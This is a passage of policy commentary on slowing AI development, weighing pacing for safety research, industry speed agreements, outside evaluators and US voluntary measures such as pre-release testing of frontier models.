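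The usual argument for pacing is that it gives safety research time to catch up. Smith thinks this might work if progress stayed steady, but that in an explosion the research would fall behind at once. That objection applies to slowing down after an explosion has begun, but it is weaker against slowing down beforehand, when people are still doing much of the research and the extra years could be useful.

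An agreement among the leading companies about how fast to go could also protect them from competitors, which would add to LeCun's fear of centralised control. Gebru and her co-authors objected in 2023 to treating the speed of development as the only choice. A company could halve its pace and still use the same data and underpaid workers. Outside evaluators would address more of these concerns than a speed limit would, provided they could publish their findings and were allowed to look for ordinary harms as well.

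The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. TVW reports that President Donald Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI, and that developers allow intelligence agencies to examine frontier models before release. The limits matter especially to people worried about present harms, because state legislatures have been so active on AI. Examination before release has supporters on both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on AI companies, consider such voluntary testing a mild intervention that could give defenders more time to prepare. They doubt that any restriction can gain more than a few months, and want governments to use that time to strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target.
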